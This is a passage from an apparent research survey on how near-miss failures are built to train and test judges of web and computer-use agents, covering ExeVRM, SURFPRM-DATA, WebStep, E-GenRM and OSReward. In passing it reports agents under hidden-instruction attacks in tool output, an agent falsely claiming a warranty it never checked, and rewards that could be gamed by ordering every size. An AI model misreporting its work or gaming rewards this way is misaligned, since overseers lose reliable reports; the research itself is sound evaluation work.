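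Changing an argument's value is the closest match to a wrong size or date. KC's program does this by reversing text or adding an offset to a number. Reversing size "XL" gives "LX", which no shop sells, so a judge could reject the run without reading the instruction. Reversing "M" changes nothing and produces an invalid negative. An offset that raises the jacket's price from $72 to $78 also produces an invalid negative. To make a convincing near miss, the program would have to choose another size that the shop sells and check that the result breaks the instruction. Ghafouri takes the first precaution by replacing patient numbers and medical codes with other real ones.

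KC calls a judge's failure to notice wrong values "argument blindness" but measures judges only on ordinary text responses, so the trajectory edits are a proposal without results. They are also meant for a different kind of judge, which reads two runs and picks the better one. Wang, Hu and colleagues similarly make slight edits to high-scoring runs to create pairs for ranking. In such a pair, the original only has to be better than the edited version. A jacket run padded with repeated page views is worse than the original, but the user still gets the right jacket. If researchers reused these edits to train a judge that accepts or rejects single runs, they would have to label the padded run a success.

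### Edits that should not change the verdict

Paired discrimination cannot identify a judge that detects edits instead of errors. Such a judge would score +1.00 because the clean parents are unedited. A test therefore also needs harmless edits, which leave the run successful.

The most informative harmless edits resemble the harmful ones. If one version of the jacket run raises the price from $72 to $84, another should raise it to $78. If one moves the delivery from 12 June to 15 June, another should move it to 13 June. A judge that compares the values with the instruction will reject the first version in each pair and accept the second, while a judge that reacts to the edit will reject both. The harmless versions would be invalid negatives if they were labelled "failure", but with the correct label they are useful tests, and training on them would penalise a judge for rejecting every altered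 value.

Ghafouri's 60 harmless edits had little effect on the judges' discrimination, so traces of editing probably do not explain the main results. But those edits were mild, such as reordering fields, and judges have proved less stable when more of the text changes. In *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce RAS-Eval, a system that checks agents' runs against formal rules. To compare it with model judges, they took runs in which an agent was under attack, for instance from instructions hidden in a tool's output, and edited the written record without changing what the agent had done.

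One judge read the record along with supporting files. The other was an agent that could inspect a restored copy of the environment. Both ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both often changed their verdict on whether the agent had completed its task:

| Edit to the record | Verdicts changed, reading judge | Verdicts changed, agent judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Add a claim that the agent succeeded securely | 16.0% | 13.9% |
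| Add a claim that it failed or acted insecurely | 17.5% | 16.1% |
| Condense the run | 21.5% | 17.9% |
| Remove the agent's reasoning | 16.6% | 13.6% |
| At least one of the four | 38.5% | 35.1% |

The judges' overall acceptance rates hide most of these changes in verdict. The reading judge accepted 42.4% of the original runs, 40.0% after the added claim of success and 44.5% after the added claim of failure. These small shifts are the opposite of what would happen if the judge simply believed the claims. Most of the changes cancelled out because some runs gained a favourable verdict and others lost one.

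These figures probably overstate the effect of harmless edits, because some verdicts might have changed if the judge had read the same record twice. In Ghafouri's study, repeated judgments disagreed 6.6% of the time. In Mohammadi's, a software update alone changed 111 of the reply-only judge's 400 verdicts, but only 8 of the step-checking judge's. Two of the edits are also not clearly harmless. Condensing a run may remove evidence, and a false claim of failure can itself make a run fail, as in AgentRewardBench's travel-time case. Removing the reasoning is the most clearly harmless of the four edits, and even that changed about one in six of the reading judge's verdicts. Researchers need to check the labels of harmless edits as carefully as those of near misses.

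A test with edits in both directions can also distinguish judges that have the same average accuracy. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) used a model to edit 16 agent transcripts to violate a scoring guide and 16 to satisfy it. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 11 of the violations and 15 of the satisfactory transcripts correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 14 and 12 right. Both average 81%, but Opus missed more violations, while Gemini wrongly flagged more satisfactory transcripts. With only 16 transcripts of each kind, these differences could be due to chance. The test was also laborious to build, because reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 violations, compared with 2 of the 16 satisfactory transcripts. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to safety guardrails in the editing model.

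## ExeVRM: keeping the run and changing the instruction

In March 2026, Song and colleagues kept successful runs and rewrote their instructions instead, a method they call adversarial instruction translation. They used it to train ExeVRM (Execution Video Reward Model), a judge for agents that operate browsers, desktop programs and phone apps.

### How a success becomes a failure

Suppose the method starts from the successful jacket run. GPT-5.2 receives part of the run, say from the product page to the confirmation screen, and writes an instruction that this part does not fulfill, such as "buy this rain jacket in size L". It also writes a short reason ("the run selects size M") and identifies the step where the mismatch first appears, in this case the click in the size menu. The reason and the step are extra training labels, so the judge learns to locate errors as well as detect them.

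The agent ordered size M, so every screenshot still shows size M, and the judge can find the error only by comparing the screenshots with the instruction.

ExeVRM reads the instruction and a video made of one screenshot per step, up to 100 screenshots. To fit them into memory, the model drops large uniform areas within each screenshot and patches that have barely changed since an earlier screenshot. A delivery date that appeared ten screens before the end is still in the video, whereas a judge that reads only the last five screenshots would miss it. But ExeVRM does not read the agent's messages, so it could not have caught the agent in AgentRewardBench that found the travel time and then told the user that the task was impossible.

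The training data, about 53,000 items, come from three sources:

| Source | Runs | Share that succeeded | Where the failures come from |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| AgentNet, human demonstrations on desktop computers | 23,000 | 50% | New instructions |
| ScaleCUA, runs on computers and phones | 7,000 | 50% | New instructions |
| OSWorld, attempts by 30 agents at 361 tasks | 23,000 | 32% | Real failures, labelled by checking programs |

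AgentNet and ScaleCUA consist mostly of successful runs, so Song and colleagues needed synthetic failures. The total number of examples matches the number of source runs, so they presumably replaced the instruction on about half of the 30,000 AgentNet and ScaleCUA runs. That would make about 15,000 synthetic failures and nearly 16,000 real ones.

### How near the misses are

The method requires only that GPT-5.2 write a plausible instruction that the run does not fulfil, so the new instruction may be close to what the agent did or far from it. On a product page, "Buy this jacket in size L" changes one requirement, while "Find out whether this jacket can be returned after 30 days" is just as plausible, but the run does nothing towards it. Song and colleagues call the results hard negatives but do not count how many requirements each new instruction changes. Some are probably near misses in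 the sense used here, but the share is unknown.

*MagicGUI-RMS* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar edit to make "easy" negatives for training a judge of single steps in phone apps. It alters successful paths by either swapping the instruction for a related but incompatible one or joining segments from different tasks. The agent then proposes an action for the altered input, and that action becomes an easy negative. The "hard" negatives are mistakes the agent made under the original instruction. GPT-4o judges 88% of the easy cases correctly but only 34% of the hard ones. The system trained on both kinds gets 94% of the easy cases and 68% of the hard ones right.

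In one of their near-miss examples, an agent booking cinema seats clicked "Confirm Seat Selection" for a screening on the wrong date. The trained judge accepted the click because it fit what was on the screen. GPT-4o, which the system uses as a second judge, detected the wrong date. Training on swapped instructions had evidently not taught the trained judge to check every value against the request.

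To get near misses from Song and colleagues' method, a researcher could write a prompt that lists the requirements in the original instruction and tells the model to change exactly one, to a value that the screens show the run did not meet. The run with its original instruction would be the clean parent, and the two items would share the same video. A judge could find no trace of editing in the video, so paired discrimination would measure little except whether the judge had read the instruction. Song and colleagues do not report such pairs.

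The instruction's wording could still reveal whether a run is a success or a synthetic failure. In the AgentNet and ScaleCUA data, GPT-5.2 wrote the instructions for the synthetic failures, while those for the successes came with the recordings. If the wording differs, a judge could learn to reject GPT-5.2's style without looking at the screens. Training a judge on the instructions alone would show how well their wording predicts the label, but Song and colleagues do not report this test.

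### Results on real and synthetic failures

The test set, ExeVR-Bench, contains 789 runs held out from the same data, almost exactly half of them successes. Song and colleagues report the first three columns below. Fail recall is calculated from those columns and the share of successes.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Success recall | Fail recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ExeVRM 8B | 84.7% | 82.9% | 87.7% | 82% |
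| Seed-2.0 Pro | 80.3% | 83.9% | 74.7% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1% | 74.2% | 76.7% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 82.7% | 66.5% | 84–86% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before training | 67.7% | 77.6% | 49.9% | 86% |

GPT-5.2's results are shown as a range because its reported accuracy and precision are slightly inconsistent. At either end of that range, ExeVRM beats GPT-5.2 and Seed-2.0 Pro because it accepts more successful runs, although it rejects slightly fewer failed ones.

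The last row shows the model that Song and colleagues trained to make ExeVRM 8B. Before training, it accepted 197 of the 394 successes and rejected 338 of the 395 failures. Afterwards, it accepted 346 successes and rejected 323 failures. The whole gain in accuracy came from successes that the model had previously rejected. The model was harsh before training and became more lenient, even though the training data included thousands of synthetic failures.

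The picture changes when the real failures are separated from the synthetic ones. One part of the test set consists of 189 agent runs on OSWorld tasks, with real failures. The other 600 runs come from AgentNet and ScaleCUA, where the failures are runs with new instructions. These are the results for the 8B model before and after training, worked out from the scores on each part:

| Test runs | Success recall, before | Success recall, after | Fail recall, before | Fail recall, after |
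|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OSWorld, real failures | 65% | 78% | 78% | 87% |
| AgentNet and ScaleCUA, synthetic failures | 45% | 91% | 88% | 80% |

Training improved both recalls on real failures, but it made the model worse at rejecting synthetic failures, the kind that the method had added to its training. The model now accepts one in five of these. This is some evidence that it did not simply learn to recognise GPT-5.2's wording, because a judge that had done so would reject nearly all of them.

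The result on real failures is also less impressive next to other judges. ExeVRM 8B judges 82.5% of the OSWorld runs correctly, level with GPT-5.2 and behind Seed-2.0 Pro at 85.1%. The runs cover only ten tasks, so small differences between judges mean little. ExeVRM's overall lead over GPT-5.2 comes entirely from the AgentNet and ScaleCUA runs.

Part of that lead may come from the labels. On Ubuntu, GPT-5.2 rejects 41 of 100 successful human runs but only 20 of 94 successful agent runs. The human runs count as successes because people recorded them as demonstrations, whereas a program checked the outcome of each OSWorld agent run. If some demonstrations fail to complete the task, GPT-5.2 is right to reject them, and ExeVRM has learned to accept them from training data with the same fault. GPT-5.2 may also wrongly reject more human demonstrations for some other reason.

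ExeVRM still rejects 22% of agents' successful runs. Song and colleagues attribute some of these rejections to trial and error, such as an agent clicking several neighbouring spreadsheet cells before it selects the right one. The judge can mistake this for failure even though the result is correct. The training data probably encourages this mistake. Human demonstrations rarely contain much fumbling, so most of the untidy videos come from OSWorld, where 68% of the runs failed. A judge can do fairly well there by treating untidiness as a sign of failure. Changing the instructions on tidy human runs doesn't correct this, because it adds no untidy successes.

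### Whether the synthetic failures helped

Song and colleagues do not train a version of ExeVRM without the synthetic failures, so their results don't show whether those failures caused the gain. Their experiments vary the screensh
resolution, the compression and how the judge receives the run. They also compare ExeVRM with judges that read one or two screenshots, but only ExeVRM is trained for the task.

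The resolution experiment does show that training improves accuracy more than sharper images do. Training on small, blurred screenshots raises the 8B model's accuracy from 67.7% to 81.5%, and sharper screenshots add another 3.2 points. The sharper screenshots raise success recall from 80.5% to 87.7%, while fail recall barely changes, from 83% to 82%. As on Mohammadi's support desk, a judge given more of the evidence rejects fewer correct runs.

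But the training data also contain about 15,000 successful demonstrations and 23,000 OSWorld runs with both outcomes. Most of the gain comes from accepting successful runs, so the successful demonstrations may account for much of it. A fair test would train the same model three times on the same successes: once with only OSWorld's failures, once with instructions swapped at random between runs, and once with GPT-5.2's instructions. If the judge trained with GPT-5.2's instructions did no better than the one trained with random swaps, careful rewriting would be wasted effort. Sun and colleagues' judge, trained on real failures alone, offers a partial comparison, though it differs from ExeVRM in other ways.

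### How invalid negatives teach harshness

A negative is invalid here if the run happens to satisfy its new instruction, and the risk is greater because GPT-5.2 is given only a segment of the run. If the segment shows the agent choosing a size but not the checkout, GPT-5.2 might write the instruction "buy the jacket with delivery by 13 June" and explain that the agent never picks a delivery date. The segment does not fulfil that instruction but the full run does, so the label is wrong if the judge trains on the whole video.

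A few such errors may not matter. Suppose a training set has 1,000 real successes and 1,000 negatives, 120 of which are invalid. Then 1,120 runs satisfy their instructions, and 11% of those are labelled failures. If the errors are spread evenly, a judge that accepts any run with an estimated success probability above 50% will still accept all 1,120.

The errors are unlikely to be spread evenly, because edits that fail to break an instruction tend to be similar. Many will set a limit that the run still narrowly meets, such as a new limit of $75 for the $72 jacket. Suppose 80 of the 120 invalid negatives are narrow successes like this one, compared with only 40 of the 1,000 real successes. Two-thirds of all narrow successes in the training set are then labelled failures, and the judge learns to reject them. Its overall success recall on an ordinary test would fall by only about four points,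 since few successes are narrow. But an agent trained with this judge would get no reward whenever it bought something priced just under the budget.

A developer may also make a judge stricter on purpose. During training, Li and colleagues give their judge +1 for a correct verdict, −0.5 for a false acceptance and −0.2 for a false rejection. If *p* is the probability that the agent's action is right, the expected reward is *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) for accepting it and (1 − *p*) − 0.2*p* for rejecting it. Accepting has the higher expected reward when *p* is above about 0.56. With equal penalties, the threshold would be 0.5. This bias is mild and affects only doubtful cases. Invalid negatives are worse because they can make the judge confident that a correct run is wrong.

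Song and colleagues checked their synthetic failures by hand and kept only the high-quality ones. They report that 100% passed an audit "on a selected subset", but do not give the subset's size or explain how they selected it. Even if 100 randomly drawn examples contained no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3.6%. No such limit can be calculated if the examples were not drawn at random.

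### A filter that dropped 179 of 10,000 pairs

The best figures on how many invalid negatives survive a filter come from a dataset for a different type of judge. *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains judges to pick the better of two possible next actions on a web page. Agents can use such a judge to choose their steps while they work. Each item in the dataset, SURFPRM-DATA, pairs an action from a successful run with an alternative on the same page.

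Many of the alternatives are single-click near misses. In a flight-booking calendar, the right action selects 28 January and the alternative selects 25 February. On a film site, the alternative is the link to the 1984 version of *Dune* instead of the 2021 one. Peng and colleagues find the alternatives with a map of each website, which records how page elements are nested and which ones users click in sequence. They built the maps from 854 successful runs on 50 sites. In about half of the pairs, the alternative is an element with text similar to the right element's but far from it on the map. In another 41%, the alternative is an element that leads away from the end of the task.

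A negative is invalid here if the alternative is also a good way to proceed. For example, the agent in the jacket run might sort the results by price before opening a jacket or open the jacket directly, and either could lead to a correct order.

To remove such pairs, Peng and colleagues showed each one to GPT-5.6 Sol and asked which action was better. If the model chose the alternative, they asked again, up to five times in all, and dropped the pair only if it chose the alternative every time. Of 10,000 pairs, 9,528 passed on the first attempt and 293 on a later one, so they discarded the remaining 179.

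This filter lets most invalid negatives through. If two actions are equally good and the model picks between them at random each time, it has a 1 in 32 chance of picking the alternative five times in a row, so the filter would keep 97% of such pairs. In practice, the model tends to repeat its choice. Of the 197 pairs that had failed four times, only 18 passed on the fifth attempt. But even if the model always repeated its choice, the filter would keep half of the equally good pairs, those where the model chose the action from the successful run.

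A manual audit confirms that the filter misses most invalid negatives. In a random sample of 100 pairs from the finished dataset, 12 of the alternatives were valid. At that rate, about 1,180 invalid negatives remain among the 9,821 pairs. Even if all 179 discarded pairs were invalid, the filter caught only about 13% of the invalid negatives. The sample is small, so the share caught could be anywhere from 8% to 21%.

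Making the filter stricter would not solve the problem. If Peng and colleagues had discarded every pair that the model got "wrong" at the first attempt, they would have removed another 293, but by the audit's estimate at least about 880 invalid negatives would still remain. This is partly because they asked the model which action is better. It can choose the one from the successful run, perhaps because that action is more direct, even though the other would also work. It would be more useful to ask whether the alternative could still lead to a correct result.

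For judges of whole runs, the corresponding question is whether the run satisfies the new instruction. A filter could keep a negative only if the model's verdict is "no" every time. That would remove more invalid negatives, but it would also remove valid near misses that the model wrongly accepts, which are the most useful examples for training a lenient judge. The model's verdict alone cannot separate the two groups. For sizes, dates and prices, a program could separate them by comparing the value from the order page with the new requirement, if it had both. Otherwise, a person would have to check the pairs where the model's verdict differs from the label. In SURFPRM-DATA that would have meant checking 472 pairs, though the audit suggests that most invalid negatives would be among the pairs where the verdict matches the label.

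### What training on these pairs achieved

Despite the errors that remain, the pairs were useful for training. Peng and colleagues trained six open models on SURFPRM-DATA and, for comparison, on about 10,000 pairs from WebArbiter, an earlier dataset built from the same successful runs. WebArbiter takes its alternatives from the actions that several models propose. In a test of choosing the better of two actions, the models scored 1.8 to 6.5 points higher on average after training on SURFPRM-DATA than after training on WebArbiter. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, chose correctly 86.3% of the time after training on SURFPRM-DATA, compared with 84.5% after training on WebArbiter and 80.9% before training on either.

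The trained judge also helped agents complete tasks. GPT-4o proposed five actions at each step on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on five websites, and the judge picked one. GPT-4o's average success rate was 46.1% with this judge and 38.2% with the one trained on WebArbiter. Without any judge it was 31.9%, but that figure comes from the earlier WebArbiter paper, so the comparison is less direct. On GitLab, a site for managing code, however, GPT-4o succeeded in 41.2% of tasks with the judge and 56.3% without it. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because GitLab's pages differ too much from the consumer sites in the training data.

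The same audit found 30 invalid negatives in 100 WebArbiter pairs, compared with 12 in SURFPRM-DATA, so cleaner labels may be part of the explanation. The datasets also differ in how similar the two actions in a pair are. In 75% of the SURFPRM-DATA pairs, both actions are of the same type and target elements that exist on the page, compared with 24% in WebArbiter. In many of the other WebArbiter pairs, a judge can reject the alternative because it refers to an element that isn't on the page.

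Closeness alone does not explain the gain either. Peng and colleagues built a third dataset with just as many close pairs and the same filter, but without the website maps. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, chose correctly 75.5% of the time with this dataset, compared with 74.2% with WebArbiter and 80.7% with SURFPRM-DATA. They conclude that the maps supply information that a single page lacks. The maps may also prevent invalid negatives, because the rule behind half of the pairs excludes any element within four links of the right one, on the grounds that such elements often lie on another valid route. Peng and colleagues do not report an audit of the third dataset, which would show whether it contains more invalid negatives. They also do not train a model on unfiltered pairs, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

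None of these scores can show whether a judge is too harsh. A judge that must pick one of two actions cannot reject both, so an invalid negative teaches it to prefer one good action over another. In the training data for a judge like ExeVRM, the same error teaches the judge that a successful run failed.

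## Shopping tasks: products that miss one requirement

An online shop that stocks almost-right products can produce near misses without anyone editing a run or an instruction. In the WebStep benchmark, Chung and colleagues deliberately include such products. The benchmark generates each instruction together with the stock, so a program can identify the correct product before any agent starts.

### Stocking a shop with near misses

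The program fills in a task template with random requirements. A template might involve finding a product with a certain detail in a certain department and adding it to the cart. The program first creates one product that meets all the requirements, then creates the look-alikes. These lack a required detail that is shown only on the product page, such as the shipping cost or an entry in the specifications. The remaining products clearly do not match.

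If an agent orders a look-alike jacket that arrives on 15 June, the label is exact because a program compares the site's own record of the cart with the instruction. Only one product qualifies, so an order for any other product is always a valid negative.

The site also logs which product pages the agent opened and which details they showed. These logs distinguish an agent that saw "15 June" and ordered anyway from one that never looked at the date. A judge can catch the first error by comparing the date with the instruction, but it can catch the second only by detecting that the date appears nowhere in the run.

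One of WebStep's scoring rules would make these labels unreliable. Under the "safe pass" rule, a run counts as successful if the agent reached the right product and gathered enough information but never took the final step. Chung and colleagues adopted the rule partly because one agent, Fara, stops by design before entering payment details. A judge of purchases should reject such a run, just as it should reject the AgentRewardBench run in which the agent left the cereal in the cart. Anyone who builds training data from WebStep should therefore label runs by the site's final state alone.

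Agents find the right item less often when there are more planted items. The table shows how often the last item an agent opened before its final action was the target, across all ten sites:

| Agent | One planted item | Two | Three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 90.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.6% | 87.9% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 78.2% | 65.2% | 51.4% |
| Fara-7B | 64.1% | 41.9% | 32.8% |
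| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 53.8% | 45.6% | 37.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.6% | 34.5% | 32.3% |

The planted items may not explain the whole decline, because each task has a fixed number of them and the tasks with three may also be harder in other ways. The percentages in the first column are all consistent with a group of only 78 tasks, so they are less certain than the size of the full benchmark suggests.

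Strong agents rarely end up with the wrong product. On the shopping site, Claude reached the right one in 178 of 180 tasks and GPT-5.4 in 172. Claude failed 31 tasks, but in 29 of them it had found the right product and went wrong afterwards. A developer who wants wrong-product near misses from a strong agent would need many runs, or tasks where the difference between the right and wrong products is harder to spot. UI-TARS reached the right product in only 36 tasks, but not all of its other runs were near misses. In one, it kept rewording its search and never opened a product.

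### When the record does not show why a run failed

A label can be exact even when a judge cannot see the reason for it. One task asked UI-TARS for a dress with a two-year warranty. The agent opened one of the planted dresses, put it in the cart without scrolling down to the specifications, and wrote that it came with a two-year warranty. The site's data prove that the run failed. A judge that sees only the record of the run can reject it for lack of evidence but cannot know that the claim is false.

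A judge that rejects runs for lack of evidence will also reject some successes. If one planted dress looks just like the target in the search results, an agent that picks between them without checking is right half the time, and with three planted dresses, a quarter of the time. A lucky run can contain the same kinds of screens and the same unsupported claim as an unlucky one, but it is labeled a success. No judge can reliably tell the two apart from the record, so some errors are unavoidable on a test that includes both. Researchers could use the site's log to find runs in which the agent never saw the deciding detail, and report them separately. Chung and colleagues test agents, not judges, so their results do not show how often a judge would accept either kind of run.

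### Products that break no stated requirement

In a real shop, several products often meet every stated requirement, but the customer still prefers one. For shopping assistants on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, *E-GenRM* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge to predict that preference. The judge reads the customer's history and two responses from the assistant. It writes a list of criteria with weights that add up to 1, scores both responses on each criterion, and picks the one with the higher weighted total.

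Sun, Zhao and colleagues build training pairs from a month of customer behaviour. They trace each purchase back through the searches and comparisons that led to it, an average of 162 recorded events. For the final recommendation, the better response is the product the customer bought, and the worse one is a product in the same category that the customer considered but did not buy. For earlier steps, a language model creates the worse response by changing one thing in the better one, for instance by contradicting a product fact or ignoring a past preference.

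Training has three stages. The model first imitates 4,492 worked evaluations by GPT-5.6 Sol. It is then trained by reinforcement learning on 1,503 more examples, with a reward for picking the right response and a smaller one when the evidence supports what it wrote under each criterion. The last stage continues the reinforcement learning on 747 examples, including 135 "personalized hard negatives". Each of these pairs two candidates that satisfy everything the customer asked for and differ only in how well they match preferences suggested by the customer's behaviour, such as material, style or brand.

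The larger version of E-GenRM, with 27 billion parameters, chose correctly in 82.6% of 373 test decisions. The best alternative, Gemini 3.8 Flash with a fixed list of criteria, scored 80.4%, or eight fewer correct decisions. E-GenRM reached 87.4% when it could look up product information and reviews, but Sun, Zhao and colleagues report no results for the other judges with the same access.

The hard negatives seem to have helped. The 9-billion-parameter version reached 78.8% accuracy with them and 73.7% when training continued without them. The difference is about 19 decisions, a large gain from 135 examples. However, the criteria the model wrote also overlapped less with the teacher model's, with recall falling by 6.3 points. Sun, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model had found useful criteria beyond the teacher's. It may also have begun to leave out criteria about stated requirements,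 which would make it worse at spotting near misses. Separate scores for pairs in which one candidate breaks a stated requirement would help settle this, but the paper does not give them.

Selecting hard examples could also let in wrong labels. One of the two selection rules keeps pairs where about half of the teachers' judgments disagree with the label, which can happen because the choice is close or because the label is wrong. Reviewers approved 94.2% of 500 randomly chosen training decisions, but errors may be more common among pairs chosen for disagreement.

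In a 14-day live test, Taobao's shopping agent had a satisfaction rate 2.3 percentage points higher than the control after training with E-GenRM as its reward model. In an offline comparison using reinforcement learning, the agent trained with E-GenRM scored higher than one trained with a Gemini judge on product suitability (0.777 against 0.759) and response quality (0.879 against 0.858), but almost the same on personal preferences (0.529 against 0.528). The higher satisfaction rate therefore does not show that the agent became better at matching personal taste.

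A product that meets every requirement should not count as a failure just because the customer preferred another. Suppose a blue and a green jacket both meet the size, price and delivery requirements, and the customer buys the blue one. The purchase suggests only that the customer preferred blue, so the label only ranks the two jackets. The same is true of the label when Wang, Hu and colleagues pair a high-scoring run with a slightly edited copy. If a developer reused the jacket pair to train a judge that accepts or rejects single runs, the green jacket would be wrongly labeled a failure, and the judge would learn to reject correct orders for not matching the customer's taste.

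However, an order can also fail a requirement that the instruction doesn't state. If the instruction gives no size but the customer's profile lists M, an order for size L is a failure. A reasonable test is whether the agent had enough information to rule the product out. A few past purchases of blue clothes aren't enough to rule out other colors.

Preferences can help to choose among runs that succeeded, but a weighted total may let them outweigh a stated requirement. Suppose a judge gives weights of 0.25 to size, 0.20 to price, 0.25 to delivery and 0.30 to style. A jacket that meets all three requirements but scores only 0.2 for style gets 0.70 + 0.06 = 0.76. A jacket that is over budget at $84 but has the perfect style gets a higher score, 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80. Sun, Zhao and colleagues train their model to put current requests ahead of conflicting past preferences, but their formula does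 not enforce this. It would be safer to check the stated requirements first and compare preferences only among the runs that pass.

### Why a wrong size can be harder to catch than a wrong colour

Even clearly stated requirements differ in how easy they are to check. Kulkarni, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *SBCO*, had a language model write a separate checking program for each requirement in a set of shopping tasks, where an agent fills a cart from a product catalogue. They compared the programs' results with the benchmark's own grades. In the table, precision is the share of a program's flags that were right, and recall is the share of real violations that it flagged:

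| Check | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Colour | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Delivery time | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Size | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Season | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Unrequested products, easiest tasks | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Unrequested products, hardest tasks | 0.14 | 0.71 |

The size check raised no false alarms but missed 40% of the wrong sizes. If a developer used it as a reward for 100 jacket orders, 20 of which were wrong only in size, it would reject 12 of the wrong orders and accept the other 8 along with the 80 correct ones. The problem could grow during training. The check is a fixed program, so it probably misses the same kinds of error every time, and an agent that makes those errors gets the full reward.

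Kulkarni and colleagues tolerate such a low recall because they use the checks to repair carts, where a missed error leaves the cart as it was but a false alarm can lead to a harmful repair. They accept any check with a precision of at least 0.80 and a recall of at least 0.55, so the size check qualifies. If used as a reward, a check that barely met this recall threshold would accept 45% of the near misses it was supposed to catch.

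The overall acceptance rate again depends on the mix of failures. These checks would accept 18% of the failures if colour, delivery and size errors were equally common, but 40% if training left only size errors. Tests of judges should therefore report results for each requirement separately.

These figures are rough because Kulkarni and colleagues used a small set of graded runs and do not say how many violations each figure is based on. A recall of 0.60 could mean that three of five violations were caught, in which case the true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

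The checks for unrequested products have the opposite fault. On the hardest tasks, about six out of seven of their flags were wrong, so a reward that relied on them could reject many correct orders. Kulkarni and colleagues left these checks out. Their system was also optimised for a score that does not penalise extra products, and it ended up with a policy that added missing products but never removed any. Under a similar reward, an agent could order the jacket in every size and get full marks. A list of requirements for a purchase therefore also needs to include a requirement that the order contain nothing else.

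### One verdict for the order or one for each requirement

A score based on the parts of an order can be much higher than the share of orders that are right. In Kulkarni and colleagues' study, repairs raised the average score for matching the required products from 83 to 94, while the share of carts graded correct rose from 50% to 79%. If every cart had four products and errors were independent, matching 83% of products would make about 47% of carts correct (0.83⁴), and matching 94% would make about 78% correct (0.94⁴).

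This difference matters when the score is a reward. The jacket task has five requirements if placing the order counts as one, along with the product type, size, price and delivery date. The size L order meets four of them. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts, of which two succeed, one ends in the size L order and five get stuck at the login page and meet no requirement. With group-relative policy optimisation, the rewards and training weights are as follows:

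| Attempts | Whole-order reward | Weight | Share of requirements met | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two correct orders | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.43 |
| One size L order | 0 | −0.58 | 0.8 | +0.99 |
| Five stuck at login | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.77 |

If the reward depends only on whether the whole order is correct, the near miss gets the same reward as the attempts that never got past the login page, so training discourages the useful steps along with the wrong one. Rewarding the share of requirements met instead reinforces the size L order about 70% as strongly as a correct one, even though the judge marked the size as wrong.

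Which reward works better depends on the other attempts in the group. If none of the eight succeeds, the whole-order reward is the same for all and the agent learns nothing, while partial credit still moves it towards the near miss. If every attempt either succeeds or meets exactly four requirements, the two methods give identical weights, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between scoring a near miss 0 and scoring it 0.8. Partial credit therefore does the most harm in groups that also contain much worse attempts, because near misses look good by comparison.

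*Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of verdict. It keeps the whole-order result and uses the requirements to give credit to individual steps. In its tests on WebShop, a simulated shop, a language model reads each finished run and marks where the agent met, broke or repaired a requirement on the product type, price, attributes or options. In the size L run, the steps that found a suitable jacket would earn credit and the choice of L would earn none. The failed order would still count against the run as a whole.

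The credit also depends on how the requirements relate to each other. If the agent selects size M on the wrong kind of product, it gets about 37% of the normal credit for the size at the default setting, but the credit for the price is not reduced. When Chen and colleagues replaced this structure with a simple sequence, in which an error reduces the credit for everything after it, a small model's success rate fell from 63.2% to 49.0%.

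A separate rule cancels the credit for size M if the agent leaves that jacket without buying it. Any judge that gives a verdict for each requirement needs a similar rule. Otherwise, it could credit the size of one jacket and the price of another, then accept an order that meets only one of the two requirements.

Step credit produced a modest gain in correct purchases. Extra training with step credit raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 84.3% to 88.5%, but that was only 1.5 points higher than the same amount of extra training without it. In a separate experiment with a model of the same size, the score for requirements met rose by 2.1 points without a clear change in the share of fully correct purchases. Chen and colleagues point out that an agent can meet more requirements without completing more purchases.

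The model that marks the steps can be lenient because it is prompted to count an attribute as met if the product "clearly has/plausibly has" it. WebShop limits the harm because its own program still grades the finished order. On a live shop, a judge would also have to grade the whole order, and it might accept the same unsupported attribute.

Separate verdicts can also make a judge harsher if it accepts only orders that pass every check. Suppose the judge recognises each satisfied requirement 97% of the time and its errors are independent. It would accept 86% of correct orders with five requirements, but only 74% of those with ten. Near misses must pass the same checks, so adding requirements makes the judge reject more of them too, even if it is no better at checking any single requirement.

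## OSReward and OS-Shepherd: training a lenient judge to reject failures

Sun and colleagues collected failed runs rather than creating them. In July 2026 they published OSReward, a benchmark for judges, and OS-Shepherd, a pair of judges trained to stop accepting failed runs. They report success recall and fail recall before and after training, so readers can see how many more successful runs the trained judges wrongly reject.

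### Runs that fooled the annotators

OSReward contains 1,019 runs on live websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows, of which 440 succeeded and 579 failed. Annotators wrote the instructions after exploring each environment, and their colleagues removed any that were ambiguous or impossible to answer. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted the tasks. Nobody edited the runs, although the phones contained decoy messages and look-alike files, a little like the look-alike products in WebStep.

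Under one unusually strict labelling rule, a run fails if the agent gives an answer it did not find or check in the environment, even if the answer is right. For example, an agent that correctly guessed a dress's warranty would fail. Because the label depends on what the agent looked at, a judge with the full record can apply the rule without knowing the true warranty.

The three annotators for each run agreed unanimously on 75% of 1,128 runs, and senior reviewers settled the other 282 together. The process also removed 109 runs with quality problems. Any two annotators agreed 83.3% of the time on the first pass. If their mistakes were independent, each was right about 91% of the time, barely better than the best judge. The benchmark in *SeekJudge* (2026) was also difficult for a human expert, who reached 80.3% precision and 84.1% recall.

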